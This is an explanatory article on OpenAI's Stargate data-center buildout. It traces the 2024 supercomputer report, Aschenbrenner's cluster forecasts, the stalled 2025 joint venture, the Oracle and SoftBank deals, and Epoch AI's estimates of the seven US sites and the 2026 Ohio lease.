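# Stargate: OpenAI's data-center venture and the AI computing buildout

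## The 2024 supercomputer plan and the trillion-dollar cluster

Stargate is the name that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses for its data-center buildout, but its meaning has changed over time. In March 2024 it was the reported name of a single supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning, which would cost up to $100 billion. In January 2025 it became the name of a joint venture that planned to invest $500 billion. By April 2026 OpenAI was describing Stargate in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as its "long-term effort to build the compute foundation" for advanced AI ("compute" means computing power). Journalists and forecasters also use the name loosely for any giant AI data center.

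### Why the clusters grow, and how to measure them

An AI company needs computing power to train each new model, which means running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data, and to serve the finished model to users, which takes further calculations for every answer. Training is the main reason single sites have grown, because the chips have to work together on one job. Engineers call a large group of chips linked in this way a cluster. According to the US think tank Institute for Progress in *Compute in America* (2024), training compute grew by a factor of one million between GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of 2018, and the best models of 2024. The basic design of the models hardly changed over those years. Companies that expect more computing to keep producing better models therefore have a strong reason to keep buying chips.

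The usual measure of a data center's size is the electric power it can draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and New York City's demand peaks at about 11 GW. Figures for the same site can differ a good deal depending on whether they give IT power or facility power. IT power includes only the AI chips, the servers around them and the network equipment. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, assumes in its *Methodology* that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. It estimates that a facility needs about 2.4 watts for each watt its AI chips use, so a site with 1 GW of facility power has only about 0.4 GW for its chips.

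Chips also improve, so a site's power is a poor guide to how much it can compute. Analysts instead measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. Epoch divides a site's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s.

### The report of March 2024

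On 29 March 2024, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati reported in The Information, a technology news site, that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were drawing up plans for a US data center with a supercomputer of "millions of specialized server chips". The executives called the supercomputer Stargate. By 2020, Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics cards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to build 'Stargate' supercomputer with millions of chips for OpenAI* (2024).

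Stargate was the last step of a five-phase plan. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024), the companies were in the middle of phase three, Microsoft was working on a smaller phase-four machine for around 2026, and Stargate would launch in 2028. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer* added that phase four could cost $10 billion and that expanding Stargate by 2030 could require up to 5 GW. The 5 GW figure most likely covers the whole facility, because it describes the power supply. The executives had discussed nuclear energy as one source of power, according to Maginative's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plan $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer*.

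Microsoft would probably pay for the plan, which could cost more than $115 billion, over triple the company's capital spending in 2023. Much of the money for the last two phases would go to chips. The design was meant to accept chips from different suppliers, whereas Microsoft's existing machines for OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia. The reported price and size are roughly consistent. Epoch now estimates that an AI data center typically costs about $30 billion per GW of facility power. At that rate, $100 billion would buy a little over 3 GW, and the full 5 GW would cost about $150 billion.

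Nearly all of this comes from people The Information did not name. Three people involved in the private conversations described the plan and its millions of chips. The $100 billion figure came from one person who had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and another who had seen some of Microsoft's initial cost estimates. Only one source said that Microsoft's decision to go ahead would depend in part on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its AI, which is probably the most important detail. Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the story. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "always planning for the next generation of infrastructure innovations", and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

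The condition was in tension with the two companies' contract, which let Microsoft commercialize OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) pointed out in *Is Microsoft's $100 billion 'Stargate' OpenAI supercomputer AI's 'Star Wars' moment?* that Microsoft would therefore have to believe its $100 billion would yield a very capable model that still fell short of AGI.

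The Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed sources, had already reported in February 2024 that Altman wanted an even larger sum, $5 trillion to $7 trillion, for a project in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build chip factories. Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024) relayed the report along with a Silicon Valley investor's complaint about "absurdist capitalism". Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. The talks included the government of the United Arab Emirates. The project was separate from the supercomputer, though the two soon appeared together in the same argument.

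### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he started with the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and projected how the world's largest training cluster would grow. His power figures cover the whole facility, including cooling and other overhead.

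| Year | Size against the GPT-4 cluster | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1× | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10× | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100× | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
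| 2028 | 1,000× | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 10,000× | about 100 million | $1 trillion or more | about 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The method is simple. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of ten every two years, and Aschenbrenner let that run to 2030. For the starting point he took public estimates that GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and counted each H100 as two to three of them. For power he allowed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than the 1.4 kilowatts he cites for an H100 with its share of the building. Cost takes one more assumption. Ten thousand times $500 million is $5 trillion, and he reaches about $1 trillion by supposing that computing per dollar improves by something like 35% a year. (Compounded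 over the full eight years, that rate would cut the bill to under half a trillion, but he also expects extra spending on new power plants and calls all the figures back-of-the-envelope.)

Total spending would be even larger, because several companies would build such clusters and most chips would run models for users. Aschenbrenner guessed that worldwide AI investment would be $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030.

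Aschenbrenner used the Stargate report to show that the growth he projected had begun. He listed it alongside Meta's purchase of 350,000 H100s, Amazon's purchase of a 1 GW campus beside a nuclear plant, and a rumored 1 GW cluster in Kuwait. He called the $100 billion cluster a rumor. The report falls short as evidence for his 2028 row, because the reported machine was at the very bottom of his cost range and would need at most half of his 10 GW, and only by 2030. Altman's trillions are even weaker evidence, because Aschenbrenner cites them as a sign that his own numbers are not idiosyncratic, then says that the widely mocked figure looks less crazy in light of those same numbers.

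So far the trend itself has held. In late 2026 the largest known AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimated that it had 1.2 GW of IT power and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch's cost per gigawatt, that is about $47 billion of equipment and construction. All three numbers match or slightly exceed the 2026 row of a forecast that many people found fantastical. The 2028 row looks harder to match. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolated the scaling of training runs and got about 2.5 million H100-equivalents for the largest run two years later, a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028.

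The last row is the weakest, starting with its price. Aschenbrenner wrote "$1T+", but at $30 billion per GW, a 100 GW cluster costs $3 trillion, and $1 trillion buys only about 33 GW. Falling chip prices may not close the gap, since Epoch finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, also expects 100 GW of data centers to take "many trillions of dollars".

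In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by the end of the decade would take 6 GW. Aschenbrenner had projected the same increase in compute but about 16 times the power, 100 GW. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double that saving, and that companies would train for three times as long. Aschenbrenner thought that if efficiency jumped unexpectedly, companies would use the same power and do more computing with it. His 100 GW is therefore a guess about how much companies will want to spend, and the compute trend alone does not require it.

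Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could supply 100 GW. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells would feed the cluster, that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He attributed the remaining barriers to permits, regulation and climate commitments. Epoch was more cautious. It expected single campuses of 2 to 5 GW to be feasible by 2030, thought more than 10 GW in one local network unlikely, and put the ceiling for a training run spread across the country at 45 GW. It thought a company willing to pay for new power stations could go further, given three to five years' notice. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone would commit the money for so large an order early enough.

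Aschenbrenner argued that each tenfold increase in investment had so far brought in enough revenue to justify the next. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024, and he simply extended that pace to predict that a large technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. He suggested that a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum for which the AI model Claude did most of the checking, called revenue his clearest miss, with the best company at about $60 billion a year in March 2026. That shortfall hardly refutes his argument, since he had forecast fiftyfold growth and was off by less than half. Still, late revenue is a more serious problem for a company that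 has borrowed money than for a forecaster, and Aschenbrenner conceded in a note that businesses might take a long time to fit early models into their work.

Aschenbrenner's historical precedents show that private investors can raise such sums. British railway investment in the 1840s came to about 40% of a year's GDP, and telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. But both booms ended in heavy losses for many investors. Aschenbrenner also thought it "pretty likely" that AGI would need only a $100 billion cluster or less, in which case the trillion-dollar cluster would depend on what companies or governments wanted after AGI.

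### Stargate as shorthand

On 2 April 2024, days after the March report, Kahn compared Stargate with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile shield that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. In his view, the shield mattered mainly because the Soviet Union could not afford to match it. He suggested that Stargate could have the same effect on Amazon or China, and imagined four or five US supercomputers costing $100 billion each within five years.

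Forecasters and policy writers focused on the project's size. Epoch used "the rumored Stargate campus" as a yardstick for what 5 GW could train in an August 2024 study. The Institute for Progress used the same scale, without the name, in a policy playbook for "5 GW Clusters in 5 Years", the last part of a series it began in June 2024. By September 2025, an executive at a supplier had described a group of server farms in the Chinese city of Wuhu as an effort to "build the Stargate of China", according to OODA Loop's *'Stargate of China' plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*.

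The same item described the American original as a $500 billion plan for the world's largest AI data center, in Texas. This confuses a single machine with a project spread across many sites. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had noted in *Stargate AI-1*, in January 2025, that the $500 billion was for many separate sites and projects. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) later counted seven locations in the United States.

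Each row in Aschenbrenner's table is a single cluster, so a company's total capacity can't be compared with it directly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. That forecast covers all of OpenAI's capacity, for both training and serving models, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI will reach the table's 10 GW row a year early. Several distant sites can in principle train one model, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* makes a case for doing so. But the companies would have to connect the sites and run them for that purpose, and a total in gigawatts doesn't show whether they have.

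In April 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus called Stargate "the second worst AI investment in history", after self-driving cars. He was judging a leaked proposal that Microsoft alone would have financed. When the joint venture appeared in January 2025, Fortune (2025) repeated his remark as a reaction from when Stargate "was first announced in April". No one had announced the project in April 2024, and the joint venture had different backers and a different budget from the leaked proposal.

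By then Microsoft and OpenAI had drifted apart, partly over how fast Microsoft was building. OpenAI kept the 5 GW figure and put it in a pitch document for the White House. However, *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*, from the trade publication DCD, reports that an OpenAI source called the figure only "illustrative" of the scale needed. For actual capacity, OpenAI turned to a 1 GW data center that the developer Crusoe was building in Texas, with Oracle as the tenant.

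## The $500 billion announcement and the joint venture, 2025

On 21 January 2025, Donald Trump's first full day back in office, he appeared at the White House with Sam Altman, Masayoshi Son and Larry Ellison to announce a new company called Stargate. Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, and Ellison founded Oracle, a US software and cloud company. The partners reused the name of the 2024 supercomputer plan and incorporated the company in Delaware as Stargate LLC.

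### The terms

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US infrastructure for OpenAI, and will "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund owned by the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank had "financial responsibility", OpenAI had "operational responsibility", and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was chairman. The technology partners were the chip designers Arm and Nvidia, along with Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI.

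The January announcement stated an intention to invest but did not commit the partners to doing so, and they were still finalizing their agreements. It also gave no figure in gigawatts, although by September OpenAI said it had announced a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment" in January.

Trump promised that Stargate would create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately", according to Just Security, while OpenAI promised hundreds of thousands and gave no date. OpenAI later estimated that 4.5 GW of new data centers would create over 100,000 jobs, but it counted short-term construction work and indirect jobs in manufacturing and local services. There are far fewer permanent jobs. A county presentation projected 800 at a later Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*.

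Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier since 2019, but gave up that position on the same day. It kept a right of first refusal, which gives it the first choice on hosting OpenAI's work and lets OpenAI go to a rival if Microsoft can't meet its needs (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). Without this change, OpenAI would presumably have needed Microsoft's consent for most of the deals it made later that year.

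The government put in no money, though Trump offered to use emergency declarations to speed up construction. Work on the first site, the Crusoe project in Abilene, Texas, had begun before the announcement, and Ellison said at the White House that data centers were already under construction in the state. The Abilene developers had first planned a cryptocurrency mine, then expanded the design for AI, according to *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets.

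### The financing plan

Stargate LLC was going to combine its owners' money with a larger amount of borrowing. Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, The Information reported. Oracle and MGX would add $7 billion between them, according to the summary of that report in Data Center Dynamics. The equity therefore comes to $45 billion, which is 45% of the first $100 billion and only 9% of the full $500 billion. (Some accounts have Oracle and MGX paying $7 billion each. That would raise the equity to $52 billion, still only about a tenth of the total, but it fits slightly less well with the 40% stake that OpenAI was reportedly getting.)

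Much of the missing $55 billion would be debt, which SoftBank was responsible for raising. The other $400 billion would come from existing investors, new investors and lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

Even the $45 billion was uncertain. OpenAI was losing money, and the $19 billion it pledged was nearly as much as the roughly $20 billion it had raised since its founding, some of it in cloud credits. It would have to sell shares or borrow to invest. The most likely buyer of those shares was SoftBank, which took on new debt and sold assets to fund the $30 billion it committed to OpenAI in 2025. SoftBank also sought a $16.5 billion bridge loan that March, and two rating agencies warned of the strain, according to Sherwood News' *Rising ambitions and skyrocketing costs*. Much of the joint venture's equity, not just its debt, probably depended on how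 much SoftBank could borrow.

Elon Musk attacked the plan's funding almost at once. He wrote that the investors "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025). Musk was then a White House official and owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor. Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know", and invited him to visit the first site. He added that what was good for the country wasn't always best for Musk's companies.

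Altman was probably right about Musk's motives, but his reply didn't address the charge. Other investors and their lenders were paying for Abilene, and SoftBank had no part in it, so Musk would have learned nothing about SoftBank's finances by visiting. That same week, the Financial Times reported that the project had not secured its funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI emerges as sole customer for proposed Stargate AI infrastructure project*. In May, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank's "immediate" $100 billion had not yet appeared. Musk never named the source of his $10 billion figure, but he seems to have been right that the funding was not secured.

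### Why the joint venture stalled

Brown and Jin (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal that Stargate LLC had not completed a single data-center deal six months after the announcement (*SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*). The partners had cut their near-term goal to one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, had told investors in June that "Stargate is not formed yet" (quoted from the Journal's report in aicounsel's newsletter, *TROUBLE IN STARGATE*). SoftBank and OpenAI answered in a joint statement that they were "moving at hyperscale and speed" on projects in several states.

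One cause was that the January terms made SoftBank responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, but did not settle who would choose the sites or own the buildings. The two companies disagreed over how much to build on land tied to SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank backs, according to Asianet Newsable. Ownership was harder to agree on, because SoftBank wanted to own what it developed and OpenAI wanted its own data centers. Renting from cloud companies can cost OpenAI more in the long run and leaves it dependent on them. The dispute was sharpest over a 1 GW site in Milam County, Texas, which OpenAI hoped would be the first data center it built itself.

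OpenAI also tried to go ahead alone. Its employees toured the country looking for sites for campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW, and executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate entity that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per GW, each campus would have cost $24 billion to $36 billion. OpenAI expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and was spending far more than it earned. The Information reported in February 2026 that lenders did not want to lend billions to a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model.

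According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which retells that report, lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. A developer usually repays its construction loan from the tenant's rent, so the lender looks mainly at whether the tenant can keep paying for the length of the loan. If the tenant fails, the lender is left with a very large, specialized building that may be hard to let again. A tenant without an investment-grade credit rating makes the loan riskier, so the lender charges more interest or refuses. When Oracle signs, it owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle, so the lender is exposed mainly to Oracle, an established company with many other customers.

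Abilene already worked this way. Crusoe is building the campus, the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital own part of it, Oracle rents it and OpenAI uses the computers. JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion for the first phase and then another $7 billion, according to a report from The Information quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The eight buildings cost $1.4 billion each, a total of $11.2 billion, so the two loans cover about 83% of construction costs. Each extra percentage point of interest on the $9.3 billion of debt would cost up to $93 million a year. These figures exclude the chips, which cost more than the buildings.

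Oracle's signature shifts the risk that OpenAI can't pay to Oracle's shareholders and bondholders. By November 2025, OpenAI's partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion in borrowing tied to the company, according to a Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion of it. OpenAI itself carried almost none of this debt, and a September Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2025) says it had not yet used any debt financing.

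The joint venture had still not recovered by February 2026, when The Information reported that Stargate LLC had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. The report cited three people who had been involved in what it called a "shelved idea". Anissa Gardizy of The Information wrote in *What OpenAI’s Stargate Issues Could Teach Anthropic* (2026) that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, joked that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*.

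The accounts of three unnamed people are weak evidence on their own, but Catz's public remark supports them, as does OpenAI's change of wording. In January OpenAI had called Stargate "a new company". By 22 July, the day after the Journal's story, it was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which could describe almost any arrangement with any partner.

### The deals that went ahead

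That phrase comes from OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), which announced the largest of the separate deals. Oracle would develop 4.5 GW of additional US capacity for OpenAI, and the two companies would share any cost overruns or savings. Together with Abilene, this brought the capacity that OpenAI called "under development" to over 5 GW, with room for more than 2 million chips. OpenAI's total included sites where construction had not begun. Altman told employees that OpenAI now expected to exceed the $500 billion. Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) notes that SoftBank was not part of the deal, even though it owned the Stargate trademark.

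In September it emerged that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025.

Later that month, Altman and Oracle's new co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, took journalists around the half-finished campus at Abilene, where OpenAI was already running some early work on Nvidia chips. During the tour, they announced five more sites, which they had picked from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states.

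| Site | Developing partner | Capacity in the September announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | over 5.5 GW for the three Oracle sites plus a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | as above |
| Wisconsin (at first only "the Midwest") | Oracle, with the developer Vantage | as above |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | up to 1.5 GW within 18 months for the two SoftBank sites |
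| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | as above |

OpenAI (2025) put the total at "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" and over $400 billion of investment in three years, counting Abilene and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave. That total is hard to reconcile with the table, where the figures already come to 7 GW without the original Abilene campus or anything from CoreWeave. Some of those figures are probably upper limits, or count part of Abilene twice. July's 4.5 GW doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Oracle would build that capacity at the Oracle sites. OpenAI didn't specify whether it was counting whole facilities or only the computers.

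OpenAI also did not explain how much of the $400 billion was for construction and equipment and how much came from the $300 billion it had agreed to pay Oracle. In January the partners had promised to invest as owners, but in the Oracle deal OpenAI is a customer. Oracle will use OpenAI's payments to recover its own investment, so adding the payments to that investment would count the same buildings and chips twice.

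Chips were the other large expense, and Altman told reporters that paying for them was the most important part of the news. The day before, Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Altman said this would let OpenAI "pay as we go" instead of buying the chips before they generated revenue. In October OpenAI added a 6 GW agreement with the chipmaker AMD and a preliminary one with Broadcom for 10 GW of custom chips. The gigawatts in these chip deals don't add to the capacity of the sites, because the chips have to be installed in data centers. The Nvidia letter was not binding, and the two companies later dropped its original terms.

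OpenAI and SoftBank settled their dispute over Milam County in January 2026, after OpenAI's negotiators had made several trips to Japan and held hours-long talks with Son. Under the agreement, SB Energy would build and own the data center, and OpenAI would sign a 1.2 GW lease and control the design, including the cooling and how the chips connect. Each company also invested $500 million in SB Energy, according to OpenAI (2026). That is less than 3% of the $19 billion each had reportedly pledged to Stargate LLC a year earlier.

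OpenAI also used the Stargate name abroad, starting in May 2025 with Stargate UAE, a project with the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It was part of OpenAI for Countries, a program whose partner governments also agree to invest in data centers in the United States. Stargate Norway and Stargate UK followed. OpenAI's partners in Stargate UK were Nvidia and the data-center builder Nscale, but OpenAI later paused the project. In October OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy for a site of up to 500 MW in Argentina. None of these projects could count toward Stargate LLC's $500 billion, because the company had promised to build in the United States.

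### The year-end target

In September OpenAI had said it was on a "clear path" to securing the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule". This was an easier target than the one set in January, because securing capacity means getting someone to sign for it, whereas the original plan was to spend the money over four years.

OpenAI missed its target of securing 10 GW of capacity, which Oracle and SoftBank were to supply over the following three years. It had secured only about 7.5 GW, according to Charlene Chen's DIGITIMES article *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. That is still a very large amount to have under contract, and Stargate's original four-year period runs until January 2029, but very little of the capacity was running. OpenAI's computing capacity from all suppliers, including those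 outside Stargate, was about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. To cover its needs in the meantime, OpenAI rented computing from Amazon and Google, two of its main competitors.

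## From joint venture to label, 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of the Abilene campus, the only Stargate site in the United States with computers running. In September 2025 Oracle (2025) had listed the expansion only as a "potential" extra 600 MW. By 2026 the figure was 900 MW, which would have taken the campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. Oracle's figure may have been lower because it counted only the computers' power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI decided to put that capacity at other locations, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. The site itself was probably not the problem, since Microsoft evidently wanted it.

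On 9 April OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told the Financial Times that nothing was new since the original commitments except "the financing environment for OpenAI". Narayan had a government's record to defend, but British rules can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also pulled back from a Stargate site in Narvik, Norway. Microsoft took over the lease there, and OpenAI will rent computing from Microsoft instead of from the developer, Nscale. One person told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft as a tenant because "they are more creditworthy". Lenders had preferred Oracle to OpenAI for the same reason.

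The Financial Times concluded that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of large separate deals with Oracle and others. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* relays the report, in which a person involved with Stargate said that OpenAI had "sidelined first-party data centres", meaning ones it would own. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", a description that largely fits the report. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a broad strategy has met its targets than whether a joint venture with owners and a budget has.

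### Ten gigawatts under contract

On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW of US capacity, a goal it had set for 2029, and that it had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that OpenAI was counting signed contracts, and describes Stargate as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-center plans. The claim is plausible, since OpenAI had reportedly secured about 7.5 GW by the end of 2025. But OpenAI did not list the contracts or say whether it was counting whole facilities or only the computers.

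Very little of this capacity was running. A week earlier, Oracle had posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which Epoch converts to about 0.3 GW of facility power, or about 3% of the contracted total. OpenAI was using much more computing than this, but renting most of it from cloud companies at other sites.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, on Nvidia GB200 systems at Abilene. Only two of the site's eight buildings seem to have been fully operational by then, so training there probably used at most about 255,000 H100-equivalents.

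### What has been built

Epoch AI's survey of the seven US sites is the best independent check on the buildout. Epoch compares satellite images and permits with regulatory filings and company disclosures, then models each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful because large chillers are hard to hide and indicate how much heat the chips will produce. In April 2026, Epoch found development under way at all seven sites. Their planned facility power totaled over 9 GW, enough for about 20 million H100-equivalents, or as much computing as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

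The method tracks buildings more reliably than the equipment inside them. Epoch first estimated that 0.6 GW was operating at Abilene, because four buildings looked finished, then halved the figure on 23 April after Oracle's post. Firmer evidence came by September, when Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started operating around 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took, but Oracle has given no date. If Epoch is right, Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and just over 1 million H100-equivalents. That makes it the second-largest known AI data center by computing capacity, behind Colossus 2. Epoch AI ranks it third by power.

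None of the other six sites was running when Epoch last updated its estimates, between May and August. Lordstown should open next. Most of its roofing was in place by the end of July, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* projects a March 2027 opening. In Shackelford County, the developer, Vantage, promised to hand over its first building in late 2026, before the computers are ready. A Texas filing now puts the end of construction in February 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and testing.

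The remaining sites are at an earlier stage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* reports two half-roofed buildings in July, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports no completed roofs in June. The latest images in its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* are from March. The Milam images show steel framing and roofing on one building, and the Michigan images show only groundwork.

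| Site | Planned IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost | Epoch's date for full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.0 million | $31 billion | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | $53 billion | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | $66 billion | end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | 2.5 million | $33 billion | end of 2028 |
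| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 2.9 million | $37 billion | end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 2.6 million | $34 billion | end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 214 MW | 0.5 million | $8 billion | March 2027 |
| All seven | 6.9 GW | 18.3 million | $263 billion | |

The seven sites would therefore cost a little over half of the $500 billion the joint venture promised, and $31 billion of that is for a site that is now running or nearly running.

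Shackelford should have about two and a half times as much computing capacity per gigawatt as Abilene. In April, Epoch projected 1.0 million H100-equivalents for Abilene's 1.2 GW of facility power, or about 0.83 million per GW, and 4.2 million for Shackelford's 2 GW, or 2.1 million per GW. This is because Abilene runs Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whereas Shackelford will open later and should get the more efficient Rubin generation.

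Epoch has since cut its Shackelford estimate to 3.6 million. The ratio is now about two to one when measured by IT power. Abilene still accounts for 12% of the power planned for the seven sites but less than 6% of the computing. These ratios are partly guesswork, because Epoch has to predict how efficient the chips of 2027 and 2028 will be.

Abilene alone now roughly matches Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026, a cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents using 1 GW and costing tens of billions of dollars. His forecast for 2028 was 10 million H100-equivalents, 10 GW and hundreds of billions of dollars. If all seven sites open on time, together they will have almost twice that much computing capacity for about the same power, because chips have become more efficient than he assumed.

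But his row is for one cluster, and these sites are spread across five states. The largest, in New Mexico, would have half the computing of his 2028 cluster and less than a quarter of its power. Even Abilene and Shackelford, only 20 km apart, would together have just 4.6 million H100-equivalents. His forecast of the total investment therefore looks about right, or even low, since OpenAI is only one of several companies building at this scale. But he seems to have overestimated how much of it would be in one cluster by 2028, at least for OpenAI.

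The schedule also leaves little room for delay. Epoch expects that five of the seven sites won't be complete until the last quarter of 2028, although it chose some of those dates cautiously. In New Mexico, for example, it added a year to the date in a stormwater permit.

### The Ohio lease

In August 2026 OpenAI signed a lease for more capacity than all seven sites combined. It will rent about 8 GW of IT power for 20 years at PORTS-Pike, a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW, about as much as the entire Abilene site, in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032.

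The first phase can mostly use existing power infrastructure, but the later ones need new power plants and a high-voltage line about 50 miles long. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the full plan includes 9.2 GW of gas generation, while the project now in permitting is for about 2 GW. Its developer hopes to start construction in early 2027. Most of the 8 GW is contracted but a long way from being built, and OpenAI acknowledges that the campus still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

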